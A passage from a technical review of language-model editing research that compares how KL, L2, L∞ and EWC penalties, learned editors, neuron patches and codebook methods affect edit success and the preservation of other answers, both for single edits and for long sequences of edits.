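| Fine-tuning, first layer only | 98.7 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 42.2 |
| Same, with L∞ limit | 81.4 | 92.9 | 72.6 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 40.3 |
| Learned editor, L2 constraint | 99.1 | 46.7 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 45.1 | 99.0 |
| Learned editor, KL constraint | 94.7 | 98.7 | 86.5 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 |

On zsRE, fine-tuning all layers on one question changed almost a third of the model's other answers. With the L∞ limit, fewer than one in twenty changed, but about a fifth of the edits failed.

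Failed edits might leave a model nearly unchanged, which would raise the average retain accuracy without any real protection. A worst-case calculation shows that this can't explain the whole gain. Suppose that the limit caused 19.35% of the edits to fail and that the models in those cases kept all their other answers. The average for the successful edits would then be

$$\frac{95.56-19.35}{80.65}\times100\%\approx94.5\%.$$

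Suppose plain fine-tuning had destroyed every other answer in those same difficult cases. Its average over the remaining cases would then be at most $67.55/80.65$, or 83.8%. Even under these assumptions, the limit protected other answers.

On FEVER, no edits failed, and the share of other answers that changed fell from 13.1% to 5.9% with the limit. But accuracy on rephrasings fell by 12 points, so the model was more likely to reverse its verdict on a claim while keeping the old verdict on another wording of it.

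Training only the first layer gave much of the same protection on zsRE, and almost every edit succeeded. Adding the L∞ limit raised retain accuracy by only 1.4 points and lowered edit success by 17 points. On FEVER, training only the first layer preserved over 99% of other answers, but fewer than half of the edits carried over to rephrasings.

With the L∞ limit on all layers, the fine-tuned models lost only 0.35% of their original accuracy on zsRE and 0.10% on FEVER. Serious damage occurred with the learned editor that used an L2 constraint. Mitchell and colleagues later cited these experiments as evidence that norm constraints don't prevent serious damage when a model is fine-tuned on one example, but that doesn't match the fine-tuning results.

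### Training an editor with an L2 or KL constraint

The learned editor, KnowledgeEditor, is a network that predicts how to change another network's weights. It makes an edit in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the edit, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
2. Read the question, the old answer and the new answer, and condense them into a list of numbers.
3. Use these numbers to calculate a change for each weight matrix.
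4. Add the changes to the weights.

For a weight matrix $W$, the change is

$$\Delta W=g\,\left(A\odot\nabla_W L+B\right),$$

where $\nabla_W L$ is the gradient and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The editor chooses the matrix $A$, which scales the gradient, the matrix $B$, which adds an offset, and the number $g$ between 0 and 1, which can shrink the whole change. It builds $A$ and $B$ from a few vectors, because choosing every entry separately would require an enormous editor.

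De Cao and colleagues trained the editor on a large set of example edits. The goal was to make the edited model give the new answer while keeping a measure of change, $C$, below a margin $m$. In the KL version, $C$ is the divergence of the edited model's outputs from the original's on other inputs. In the L2 version, it is the distance between the two sets of weights. Training solves

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;L_{\text{edit}}+\alpha\,(C-m),$$

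where $\phi$ stands for the editor's own weights. The multiplier $\alpha$ acts as a penalty strength that adjusts itself, rising when the change exceeds the margin and falling when it stays below. Whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of edits, they multiplied the margin by 0.8. The KL margin fell in this way from 0.1 to 0.001 on FEVER and from 0.001 to 0.00001 on zsRE.

With the KL constraint, the edited models kept about 98% of their other answers on both datasets. On zsRE, the edits succeeded more often than fine-tuning with an L∞ limit. Allowing repeated updates raised the success rate on zsRE to 99.2%, with 97.8% of other answers kept. Training the editor on rephrasings as well raised accuracy on FEVER rephrasings from 82.7% to 95.3% without reducing the share of other answers kept.

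With the L2 constraint, the edited models kept fewer than half of their other answers. On FEVER, this would happen if each edit made the model give the new verdict to almost every claim. If the original model judged a share $p$ of the claims true, such edits would keep an average of $2p(1-p)$ of its verdicts, which is at most half.

De Cao and colleagues conclude that a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in the outputs. The comparison supports this, but it doesn't show that L2 penalties fail in ordinary fine-tuning. The L2 version of the editor received no training signal about other inputs, whereas the KL version was trained on how its edits affected them. The result also depends on the constraint's margin, which they don't give for the L2 version. If it was loose, the constraint may have had very little effect.

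Fine-tuning with no constraint kept 67.6% of the other answers on zsRE, while the L2 editor kept 46.7%. Fine-tuning stops as soon as the answer changes, but the editor had learned to make a single update large enough to work on nearly every edit. Much of the damage may therefore come from the way the editor updates the model.

### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Mitchell and colleagues tested a KL penalty directly on single edits. They compared plain fine-tuning on the edit example (FT) with the same training plus a KL penalty on other inputs (FT+KL). Both methods had at most 100 steps and changed only some of the weights in the model's last few blocks. FT+KL minimised

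$$c\,L_{\text{edit}}+D_{\text{KL}}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{new}),$$

with $c=0.01$ for most models and 0.001 for GPT-J. The penalty therefore had 100 or 1,000 times the weight of the edit loss. Mitchell and colleagues found that a larger $c$ made the penalty almost useless.

Each step measured the divergence on one newly drawn input, so an edit used at most 100 inputs. The paper calls this baseline an "oracle" because it needs the training set at the time of the edit, and the person editing the model may not have that set.

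They also developed their own editor, MEND, which learns to convert the gradient from one example into a better change to the weights. A gradient for a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns has $d^2$ entries, or 100 million if $d=10{,}000$. But for each token, the gradient is the product of just two vectors, the layer's input $u_i$ and the error signal $\delta_i$ at its output:

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_i\delta_i u_i^\top .$$

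MEND passes these vectors, with $2d$ entries in total, through a small network that returns adjusted vectors $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde\delta_i$. It then subtracts $\alpha\sum_i\tilde\delta_i\tilde u_i^\top$ from the weights, where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. MEND trains the network on many example edits. The training loss has the same KL term as FT+KL, but multiplies the edit term by 0.1.

In the text-generation experiments, each edit taught the model a ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage. A "rephrasing" was the same passage with part of its beginning removed. Drawdown here is the rise in perplexity on other text. The last column shows drawdown divided by edit success, a rough measure of how much damage the edits did relative to their success.

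| Model | Method | Edit success | Drawdown | Drawdown ÷ success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2, 82 million weights | FT | 0.29 | 0.938 | 3.23 |
| | FT+KL | 0.17 | 0.059 | 0.35 |
| | MEND | 0.86 | 0.225 | 0.26 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | FT | 0.55 | 0.195 | 0.35 |
| | FT+KL | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
| | MEND | 0.81 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | FT | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
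| | FT+KL | 0.36 | 0.109 | 0.30 |
| | MEND | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.04 |

The KL penalty clearly protected other answers in GPT-Neo and distilGPT-2. On GPT-Neo, it reduced drawdown by 87% and edit success by 27%, so fewer successful edits can't fully explain the lower drawdown. It worked badly on GPT-J, where it reduced drawdown by only 13% and edit success by more than half. GPT-J also had the strongest penalty, which may be why so many of its edits failed.

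Edit success combines the edited passage with its shortened versions, so the figures don't show whether FT+KL more often failed to make the edit or to generalise it. Mitchell and colleagues also report only one penalty strength for each model, so readers can't compare the damage from FT and FT+KL at the same level of edit success.

On GPT-J, MEND made more successful edits than both fine-tuning methods and had less drawdown. On GPT-Neo, it had more drawdown than FT+KL but twice the edit success. A KL term can therefore be compatible with a high success rate if it is used to train an editor in advance. MEND became less reliable when it made many edits at once. On zsRE, edit success fell from 0.98 for single edits to 0.67 for a batch of 125, and accuracy drawdown rose from 0.002 to 0.012.

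The question-answering and fact-checking experiments say little about whether the KL penalty protects other answers. Accuracy drawdown was below 0.001 with or without it in all four models, so there was no measurable damage to prevent. Edit success still fell:

| Model and task | FT edit success | FT+KL edit success |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, FEVER | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| BART, zsRE | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| T5-XL, zsRE | 0.58 | 0.55 |
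| T5-XXL, zsRE | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The fall on FEVER is more serious than it looks. About half of the target labels already matched the model's answer, so an editor that did nothing would score about 0.5. The penalty cut fine-tuning's gain over that baseline almost in half, from 0.26 to 0.14.

Accuracy drawdown also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all of BART's layers, 32% of its other answers on zsRE changed, but its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point from 22.1%. Mitchell and colleagues changed fewer of BART's weights, so they may have disturbed fewer answers, but accuracy drawdown can't show how many answers changed.

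Another reason they suggest for the low drawdown in the T5 models is that these models may not have finished learning to answer questions. An edit could then act as a little extra training on the task, offsetting some of the harm.

### The missing test of a plain L2 penalty

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on single edits with a plain L2 penalty added to the loss. Zhu and colleagues tried a hard L2 limit on batches of facts but reported only the L∞ results. De Cao and colleagues used the L∞ limit for fine-tuning and an L2 constraint only for the learned editor. Mitchell and colleagues cited De Cao's results as a reason to use a KL penalty instead. The published evidence against L2 penalties for single edits therefore comes mainly from a different method, the learned editor.

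Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test in *Editable Neural Networks*, using EWC's weighted L2 penalty. They made 1,000 isolated edits to a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a 6.3% error rate. Each edit taught the network a randomly chosen label for one image within ten training steps. They measured drawdown as the average change in the error rate over the whole test set. The table compares edits to the same group of layers using two optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes.

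| Optimiser | Drawdown without penalty | Drawdown with EWC | Edit success with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.3 points | 1.92 points | 100% |
| RMSProp | 1.77 points | 1.24 points | 98.1% |

EWC reduced drawdown by 64% with gradient descent and 30% with RMSProp, and nearly all the edits still succeeded. This is evidence that weight penalties can protect a network during a single edit. But the network chose among only ten classes, and the experiment didn't test whether the edits carried over to similar images. It also used a weighted penalty, so it doesn't show how well plain L2 would do.

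The choice of optimiser mattered as much as the penalty. RMSProp without EWC caused slightly less damage than gradient descent with it. RMSProp adjusts the step size for each weight, and Sinitsin and colleagues found that this made edits more local. Editing with Adam, another common optimiser, caused a drawdown of 19.4 points even after they tuned its settings. An experiment that compares a penalty with only one version of fine-tuning can therefore make the penalty look much more or less useful than it is.

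### Stronger baselines and harder tests

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) shows how much the baseline matters for language models too. It describes single edits made with ordinary optimisers, with the type, step size and number of steps tuned for each dataset. On FEVER, plain fine-tuning of a model similar to BERT succeeded on every edit and kept 98.8% of the other answers. De Cao and colleagues' KL-trained editor did equally well, but when they fine-tuned all layers, they kept only 87.0%. On a simple task with two possible answers, a penalty may add little to careful fine-tuning.

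On zsRE, the tuned baseline kept only 74.7% of other answers, so a penalty still had a lot of damage to prevent. But an editor trained with De Cao and colleagues' objective kept slightly fewer, 71.6%, compared with 98.7% in their own experiments. These later experiments corrected the model's actual mistakes instead of choosing a target from its lower-ranked answers. They also used different data and training, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The KL constraint's excellent result on zsRE may not hold for realistic corrections.

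Most of these experiments tested other answers on randomly chosen inputs, which can miss damage to related facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced a harder dataset, CounterFact, which contains false facts to which a model initially assigns low probability. One edit changes the model's answer for the physicist Pierre Curie's field from "physics" to "medicine". The tests check whether the model still gives "physics" a higher probability than "medicine" for other subjects with the same original answer, such as other physicists. The table gives the results, in percent, for single edits to one layer with and without an L∞ limit.

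| Model | Method | Edited fact | Rephrasings | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | With L∞ limit | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J | Before editing | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | With L∞ limit | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |

The L∞ limit prevented almost all the damage to related subjects in GPT-J and most of it in GPT-2 XL. Nearly every edit still worked when the prompt used the original wording, but the success rate on rephrased prompts fell by about half. After the edit about Curie, for example, GPT-2 XL described him as working in medicine in some contexts and physics in others.

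A test on random questions would have missed both the damage and the protection. On zsRE, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of unrelated questions correctly before editing, 23.2% after plain fine-tuning and 23.4% after fine-tuning with the limit. Mitchell and colleagues found near-zero accuracy drawdown on zsRE, but there could therefore have been similar damage to related facts that their test didn't detect.

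Editing one fact about a person can also change the model's answers about other facts about them. In another experiment in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, fine-tuning without a penalty changed one fact about a person, such as an award they had won. The model then kept its earlier answer to only 41.5% of questions about a different fact, such as where the person studied, compared with 58.6% of randomly chosen questions.

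*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that, for single edits to GPT-2 XL, training on the edit together with 15 similar facts worked better than training on it with random facts. The method did not use a KL penalty, but the result suggests that randomly drawn inputs may have been a poor choice for measuring the penalty in FT+KL.

Some newer work supports using KL penalties to protect other answers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes an editor that changes only a small set of neurons for each fact in models such as Llama 2. It reports that removing the KL constraint significantly reduced locality, the degree to which other answers stay the same, unless some layers were also frozen. Researchers are still developing both kinds of protection. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) preserves the relative probabilities of other answers during fine-tuning, and *FisherEdit*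 (2026) penalises changes to weights according to the weights' Fisher information.

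## What happens when single edits follow one another?

In a long series of edits, a model can keep most of its other answers and still lose most of its earlier corrections. Huang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned models with a KL penalty on one mistake after another. The penalty preserved accuracy on other questions almost completely on FEVER but only slightly on zsRE, and the models kept fewer past edits than under plain fine-tuning. Results for EWC vary between experiments, and none of these experiments included a plain L2 penalty.

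### A stream of real mistakes

Huang and colleagues set aside part of each dataset's training data as a source of mistakes. Their BERT model correctly judged 88.3% of the 10,496 claims set aside from FEVER, and their BART model correctly answered 47.9% of the 5,317 questions set aside from zsRE. They divided each set into 20 streams and ran every editor on every stream, starting from the original model each time. On average, the models made about 63 mistakes per FEVER stream and 139 per zsRE stream.

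Plain fine-tuning (FT) trained the model on each mistake until it gave the right answer. FT+KL added a KL penalty, which compared the model's outputs before and after the edit on random batches of 512 examples from a pool of 40,000. The table gives averages over the 20 streams when training could change all the weights. Training and test retention (the retain rates) are accuracy at the end of the stream divided by accuracy at the start.

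| Measure | FEVER: FT | FEVER: FT+KL | zsRE: FT | zsRE: FT+KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the edit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success on rephrasings | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Edit retention | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Training retention | 0.968 | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.889 |
| Test retention | 0.994 | 1.011 | 0.910 | 0.925 |

On FEVER, the KL penalty prevented almost all the damage to other answers. The model lost 3.2% of its accuracy on training data with FT and 0.2% with FT+KL. On zsRE, it prevented only about a sixth of the loss in test accuracy, which fell from 23.1% to about 21.0% with FT and 21.4% with FT+KL. The reported standard deviations suggest that these differences are real, since each is more than twice its standard error.

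The penalty also made the model lose many of its past edits, especially on FEVER. Of 63 corrections, FT kept about 52 and FT+KL about 31. On a sample of 10,000 training claims, the penalty preserved about 280 correct verdicts that FT would have spoiled, so by count it still prevented more errors than it caused. But the roughly 21 additional corrections it lost were for mistakes that someone had already found and fixed.

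The same trade-off appeared when training changed only the last layer. On FEVER, the penalty raised training retention from 0.893 to 0.968 and lowered edit retention from 0.59 to 0.45. On zsRE, it raised test retention from 0.924 to 0.933 and lowered edit retention from 0.30 to 0.28.

FEVER has only two verdicts, so a model that forgets an edit returns to its original mistake. The penalty did little to prevent this because it measured change on randomly chosen examples. Huang and colleagues updated the pool of examples during editing, but even if it held all 63 past edits, a batch of 512 would contain fewer than one of them on average. Training also stopped as soon as the model gave the right answer. Because the penalty limited how much the model changed, the new answer may have been only slightly more probable than the old one, which would make it easier for a later edit to reverse.

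Learned editors did far worse. MEND and KnowledgeEditor, both trained with a KL term, had done well on isolated edits. In the zsRE streams, only 41% of MEND's edits and 9% of KnowledgeEditor's succeeded, and both editors reduced the model's accuracy on other questions to zero. They worked for the first few edits and then failed. Each had been trained to edit the original model, but every edit changed the model's weights. Retraining the editor after each edit would have taken hours.

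### One neuron for each mistake

Huang and colleagues' own method, Transformer-Patcher, freezes all the original weights and adds a neuron, called a patch, for each mistake. The patches go into the model's last feed-forward layer, which takes a vector $q$ for each token and computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(q)=\mathrm{Act}(qK+b_k)\,V+b_v .$$

The columns of $K$ act as keys and the rows of $V$ as values. The better $q$ matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to its output. The function $\mathrm{Act}$ reduces poor matches to almost nothing, and $b_k$ and $b_v$ are fixed offsets. A patch adds one more key $k_p$, value $v_p$ and offset $b_p$:

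$$\mathrm{FFN}_p(q)=\mathrm{FFN}(q)+a_p v_p,\qquad a_p=\mathrm{Act}(q\cdot k_p+b_p).$$

When the activation $a_p$ is zero, the edit does not change the layer's output. Correcting a FEVER example takes one patch, while correcting a zsRE example takes one patch for each wrong token, up to five.

The training loss for a single patch is

$$L=L_{\text{edit}}+e^{-(q_e\cdot k_p+b_p)}+10\,L_{\text{memory}} ,$$

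where $q_e$ is the vector that led to the mistake. The first term rewards the right answer, and the second switches the patch on for $q_e$. The memory loss switches it off for everything else. It uses vectors stored from 40,000 other examples, picks the 1,000 that activate the patch most strongly, and penalises those activations. It also pushes the patch to respond more strongly to its own mistake than to any stored example.

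With this method, the models kept all their past edits on FEVER and 99% on zsRE. Test retention was 1.000 on FEVER and 0.996 on zsRE. The edits carried over to 82% of rephrasings on both datasets. One edit took 7.1 seconds on FEVER and 18.9 on zsRE.

Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the memory loss with a KL penalty.

| What restrains the patches | FEVER: edit retention | FEVER: test retention | zsRE: success on the edit | zsRE: edit retention | zsRE: test retention |
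|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.844 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.154 |
| KL penalty | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.710 |
| Memory loss | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

On FEVER, the KL penalty worked almost as well as the memory loss. The models kept 99% of their past edits, compared with 49% under FT+KL, where every edit changes the same weights and later edits can overwrite earlier ones. A model can therefore keep its past edits under a KL penalty if each edit has its own weights.

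On zsRE, the KL penalty prevented much of the damage that unrestrained patches caused, but the model still lost 29% of its test accuracy. The penalty also made patches respond less strongly to the mistakes they were added to fix. Their average activation on those mistakes was 1.12, compared with 6.78 for patches trained with the memory loss, which helps explain why 6% of the edits failed.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because the memory loss also used far more examples at each step. The memory loss needs only one multiplication per stored vector, so it can check all 40,000 at once. A KL penalty has to run both the old and the new model on every example, which limits the batch size. The memory loss also focuses on the worst cases, whereas a KL penalty averages over the batch.

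### More than a thousand edits

In another test, Huang and colleagues joined the 20 streams into one. The original models made 1,231 mistakes on the full set of FEVER claims and 2,766 on the zsRE questions.

| Dataset | Method | Edits made | Edit retention | Training retention | Test retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | FT+KL | 1,250 | 0.16 | 0.998 | 1.002 |
| | Transformer-Patcher | 998 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
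| zsRE | FT+KL | 2,821 | 0.14 | 0.936 | 0.974 |
| | Transformer-Patcher | 2,308 | 0.97 | 0.912 | 0.948 |

On zsRE, FT+KL had better locality than Transformer-Patcher, meaning it kept more of the model's accuracy on other questions, on both training and test data. But it kept only 14% of the past edits, or about 400 out of 2,821.

The FEVER result is even more lopsided. A model that undid every edit and returned to its original weights would have training and test retention of exactly 1 and edit retention close to 0. FT+KL's scores were close to these, with about 84% of the corrected verdicts wrong again by the end.

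FT+KL also did better on the zsRE test questions after 2,821 edits than after about 139, when test retention was 0.925. The edits in this experiment taught the model correct answers to real questions, so a long stream of them was also extra training on the task, which may have repaired some of the damage. Huang and colleagues don't report a long run of FT alone, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

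The editor acts only when the current model makes a mistake, so the number of edits also shows how earlier edits affected later examples. On zsRE, Transformer-Patcher needed 458 fewer edits than the original model had mistakes, so some edits must have prevented later mistakes. FT+KL needed 55 more edits than the original model had mistakes, so it caused slightly more later mistakes than it prevented. Transformer-Patcher does make the model larger, by 1.4% on FEVER and 4.5% on zsRE by the end of the run.

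### The claim about irrelevant inputs

These results only partly support Huang and colleagues' statement that KL and L2 penalties can hardly maintain a model's accuracy on irrelevant inputs. If irrelevant inputs are ordinary questions that no edit was about, FT+KL preserved all of the model's accuracy on FEVER and 92.5% of it on the zsRE test questions. The damage on zsRE may be greater than this, because accuracy doesn't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another. The results for patches with a KL penalty support the statement more strongly, but only on zsRE.

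The claim that the KL penalty fails on "irrelevant inputs" is much better supported for past edits. Huang and colleagues count these among the inputs an edit should leave alone, because their definition of locality requires that a new edit not disrupt the results of earlier ones. By that standard, FT+KL failed on both datasets and did worse than FT. However, a reader who takes "irrelevant inputs" in the usual sense would wrongly expect the penalty to fail at what it did best.

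The experiments provide no evidence about L2 penalties. The closest tests in a stream of edits used EWC's weighted penalty.

### EWC on a stream of edits

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, compared plain fine-tuning with EWC on three streams of edits:

- A small T5 model with 60 million weights, trained to answer questions from people's web searches, received 1,000 edits from zsRE. These consisted of 200 questions in five wordings each.
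- A BERT model sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic (the SCOTUS dataset). The edits corrected its mistakes on documents from later years, when the rules for assigning topics had changed.
- GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, learned 1,392 sentences from Wikipedia biographies to replace false ones that another language model had written.

T5 is scored by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, BERT by accuracy, and GPT2-XL by perplexity, where lower is better. Unlike Huang and colleagues' retain rates, these scores are not divided by the original score.

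| Stream | Tested on | Original model | FT | EWC | FT with retraining on past edits | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Original task | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| | Past edits | – | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SCOTUS | Original task | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Past edits | – | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| GPT2-XL | Ordinary web text | 16.0 | 1,449 | 1,486 | 2,394 | 15.8 |
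| | Past edits | 132.7 | 28.1 | 29.2 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

EWC clearly helped only on SCOTUS, where it prevented about a third of the loss on the original task and hardly affected past edits. On zsRE, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. GPT2-XL could no longer predict ordinary text after either method. The Fisher information may be one problem, because EWC normally calculates it on the old training data. Hartvigsen and colleagues assume that an editor has no access to those data, and they don't say in their description of the baseline what they used instead.

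Periodically retraining on past edits had almost the opposite effect to Huang and colleagues' KL penalty. On zsRE, retraining raised the score on past edits to 0.99 but cut the score on the original task to 0.27. Each method protected the kind of examples it used, which were mostly old training examples for the penalty and only edits for the retraining.

### Storing edits outside the weights

GRACE, Hartvigsen and colleagues' own method, doesn't change the model's weights. It stores the edits in a codebook attached to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model made the mistake being corrected, and the value is a replacement for the layer's output. When someone asks a question, GRACE compares the vector entering the layer with the stored keys. If the nearest key is within its radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with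 the stored value. Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged.

A new edit changes the codebook in one of three ways:

1. If no existing key is close, GRACE adds an entry and trains its value until the model gives the desired answer.
2. If a nearby key already leads to the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius to cover the new question.
3. If a nearby key leads to a different answer, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

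This keeps the codebook small when many edits share an answer. The 1,000 zsRE edits needed only 137 keys. Past edits survive because a new one can shrink an old entry's radius but can't overwrite its value. An edit can also be removed by deleting its entry. However, the model runs about a third more slowly, and an edit doesn't update other facts that follow from it. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID doesn't change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

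Rephrasings are a greater weakness. An edit about "the prime minister of the UK" changes the answer to a question about "the UK PM" only if the question's vector falls within the radius. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 zsRE edits to the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2. With GRACE, the model kept 93% of the edits and all its answers to unrelated questions, but gave the new answer to only 8% of rephrasings.

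### Fine-tuning and EWC in larger models

Wang and colleagues also tested two kinds of fine-tuning on the same model. They measured how many of the edited examples the final model still answered correctly, and how many of its answers to unrelated questions were unchanged.

| Method | Measure | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | Edits retained | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
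| | Other answers unchanged | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| EWC | Edits retained | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| | Other answers unchanged | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Damage built up in the one-layer baseline, which left 96% of the other answers unchanged after one edit but only 3% after 1,000. Wang and colleagues describe this baseline as including a KL penalty. *LEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024) gives the same figures for 100 and 1,000 edits but describes the method only as fine-tuning one layer, so it's unclear whether the figures are evidence about KL penalties.

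With EWC, Wang and colleagues' model kept most of its edits but lost nearly all its other answers, the reverse of what happened with FT+KL in Huang and colleagues' long runs. But it had already lost those answers after one edit, so the length of the series can't have been the cause. EWC had reduced the damage from isolated edits in Sinitsin and colleagues' experiments with an image classifier, so the result may be due more to how Wang and colleagues trained this baseline than to the penalty.

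Fully protecting the original model doesn't protect past edits. Wang and Li froze Llama 2's weights and trained several small added networks, with a router to choose which one to use for each input. They made 1,000 zsRE edits in 100 batches of ten. Nearly every edit worked right after its batch, but only about 60% still worked at the end, and some of the earliest batches scored close to zero. In their main comparison, a similar method left every tested answer to unrelated questions unchanged but kept only 70% of the edits.

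The order of the edits also mattered. When Wang and Li shuffled the same 1,000 edits and made them again in ten batches, the share that survived varied by more than 20 percentage points. A researcher who compares two editors on a single sequence could easily mistake a favorable order for a better method.

### Sudden collapse

Accumulated damage can ruin a model's general abilities as well as cause wrong answers. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that even a single edit could do this when made with ROME, a popular editing method that writes a fact into one layer with one calculated change to its weights. They tested each fact in CounterFact as a separate edit and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 1,000. This happened with 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2.

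Standard locality tests could miss a collapse. After an edit that changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL got a perfect score on the locality test. But its perplexity had risen from 68 to 6,275, and it did little better than guessing on a test of physical common sense.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the sudden collapses to a flaw in ROME's code. In the published method, the change to the weight matrix $W$ is

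$$\Delta=(v-Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

where $k$ is a key that represents the prompt, $v$ is the output needed for the new answer, and $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The key is an average over versions of the prompt with random text in front. The code used this average in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. With a single key, the denominator is always positive. With two different keys it can be close to zero, which makes the change enormous.

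Using the averaged key throughout removed the sudden collapses. After 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, the model still preferred the new answer for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% with the original code. But the gradual damage remained. On facts about related subjects, the corrected method scored 80.6% for isolated edits and 59.5% after the 5,000 edits.

The correction may make edits less effective for the facts that had caused collapses. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that a similar fix kept the models stable but often failed to edit those facts. Adding random text before the question at test time raised success on the edited prompts to 100% in GPT-2 XL, but the model gave the new answer for only 17% of rephrasings.

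Sequential fine-tuning also damaged models, which the flaw in ROME can't explain. Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning with an L∞ limit, the norm constraint that had protected other answers well in isolated edits. After 107 ordinary edits in a row, Llama 2's perplexity rose from 37 to about 2,170, and its accuracy on the common-sense test fell from 78% to 58%, where guessing would score 50%. ROME left the model almost intact on the same edits. GPT-J was damaged less by constrained fine-tuning, though its perplexity rose fivefold after 107 edits chosen from those that had caused collapses.

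A limit on each edit doesn't necessarily limit the total change. If every edit may move each weight by up to $\delta$ from where the previous edit left it, 107 edits can move a weight by up to $107\delta$. An L2 penalty measured from the latest model also lets changes add up. Measuring it from the original model would prevent this, but would also pull the model back towards the mistakes that earlier edits had corrected.

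### Later fine-tuning can erase edits

Edits also have to survive ordinary training, since companies often fine-tune a model for new tasks after correcting it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and training method. The table gives the share of 1,000 zsRE edits that worked before and after the models were fine-tuned on common-sense questions, either by updating all their weights or by training only the small set that LoRA adds. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should not affect existing knowledge.

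| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Later training erased anywhere from almost none to about four fifths of the edits that had worked. AlphaEdit stores its edits in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, which protects old answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this also makes the edits fragile, because later training can change those directions freely. But AlphaEdit's edits to GPT-J survived full fine-tuning almost intact, so this can't be the whole explanation.

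A model that loses an edit doesn't always return to its original answer. In one case, an edit had changed the model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edits with facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. Editing reduced the share of original facts that the model answered correctly from 100% to about 80%, and later fine-tuning hardly changed that share. Fine-tuning generally made the model lose edits more easily than original facts. Freezing the edited layer helped the model keep its edits. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, the model kept its edits about as well as its original facts.

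Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 2, where fine-tuning only the unedited layers seemed to erase more edits than fine-tuning all layers. That comparison may contain an error. They give success rates after fine-tuning all layers of 98% for 100 edits and 91% for 1,000. These match their main results for GPT2-XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, but the corresponding results for Llama 2 are 61% and 57%. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers gave 72% and 60%, which would be a small improvement over the Llama 2 figures, in line with Wen and Zhang's result.

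## Why would a penalty protect less on single edits than across tasks?

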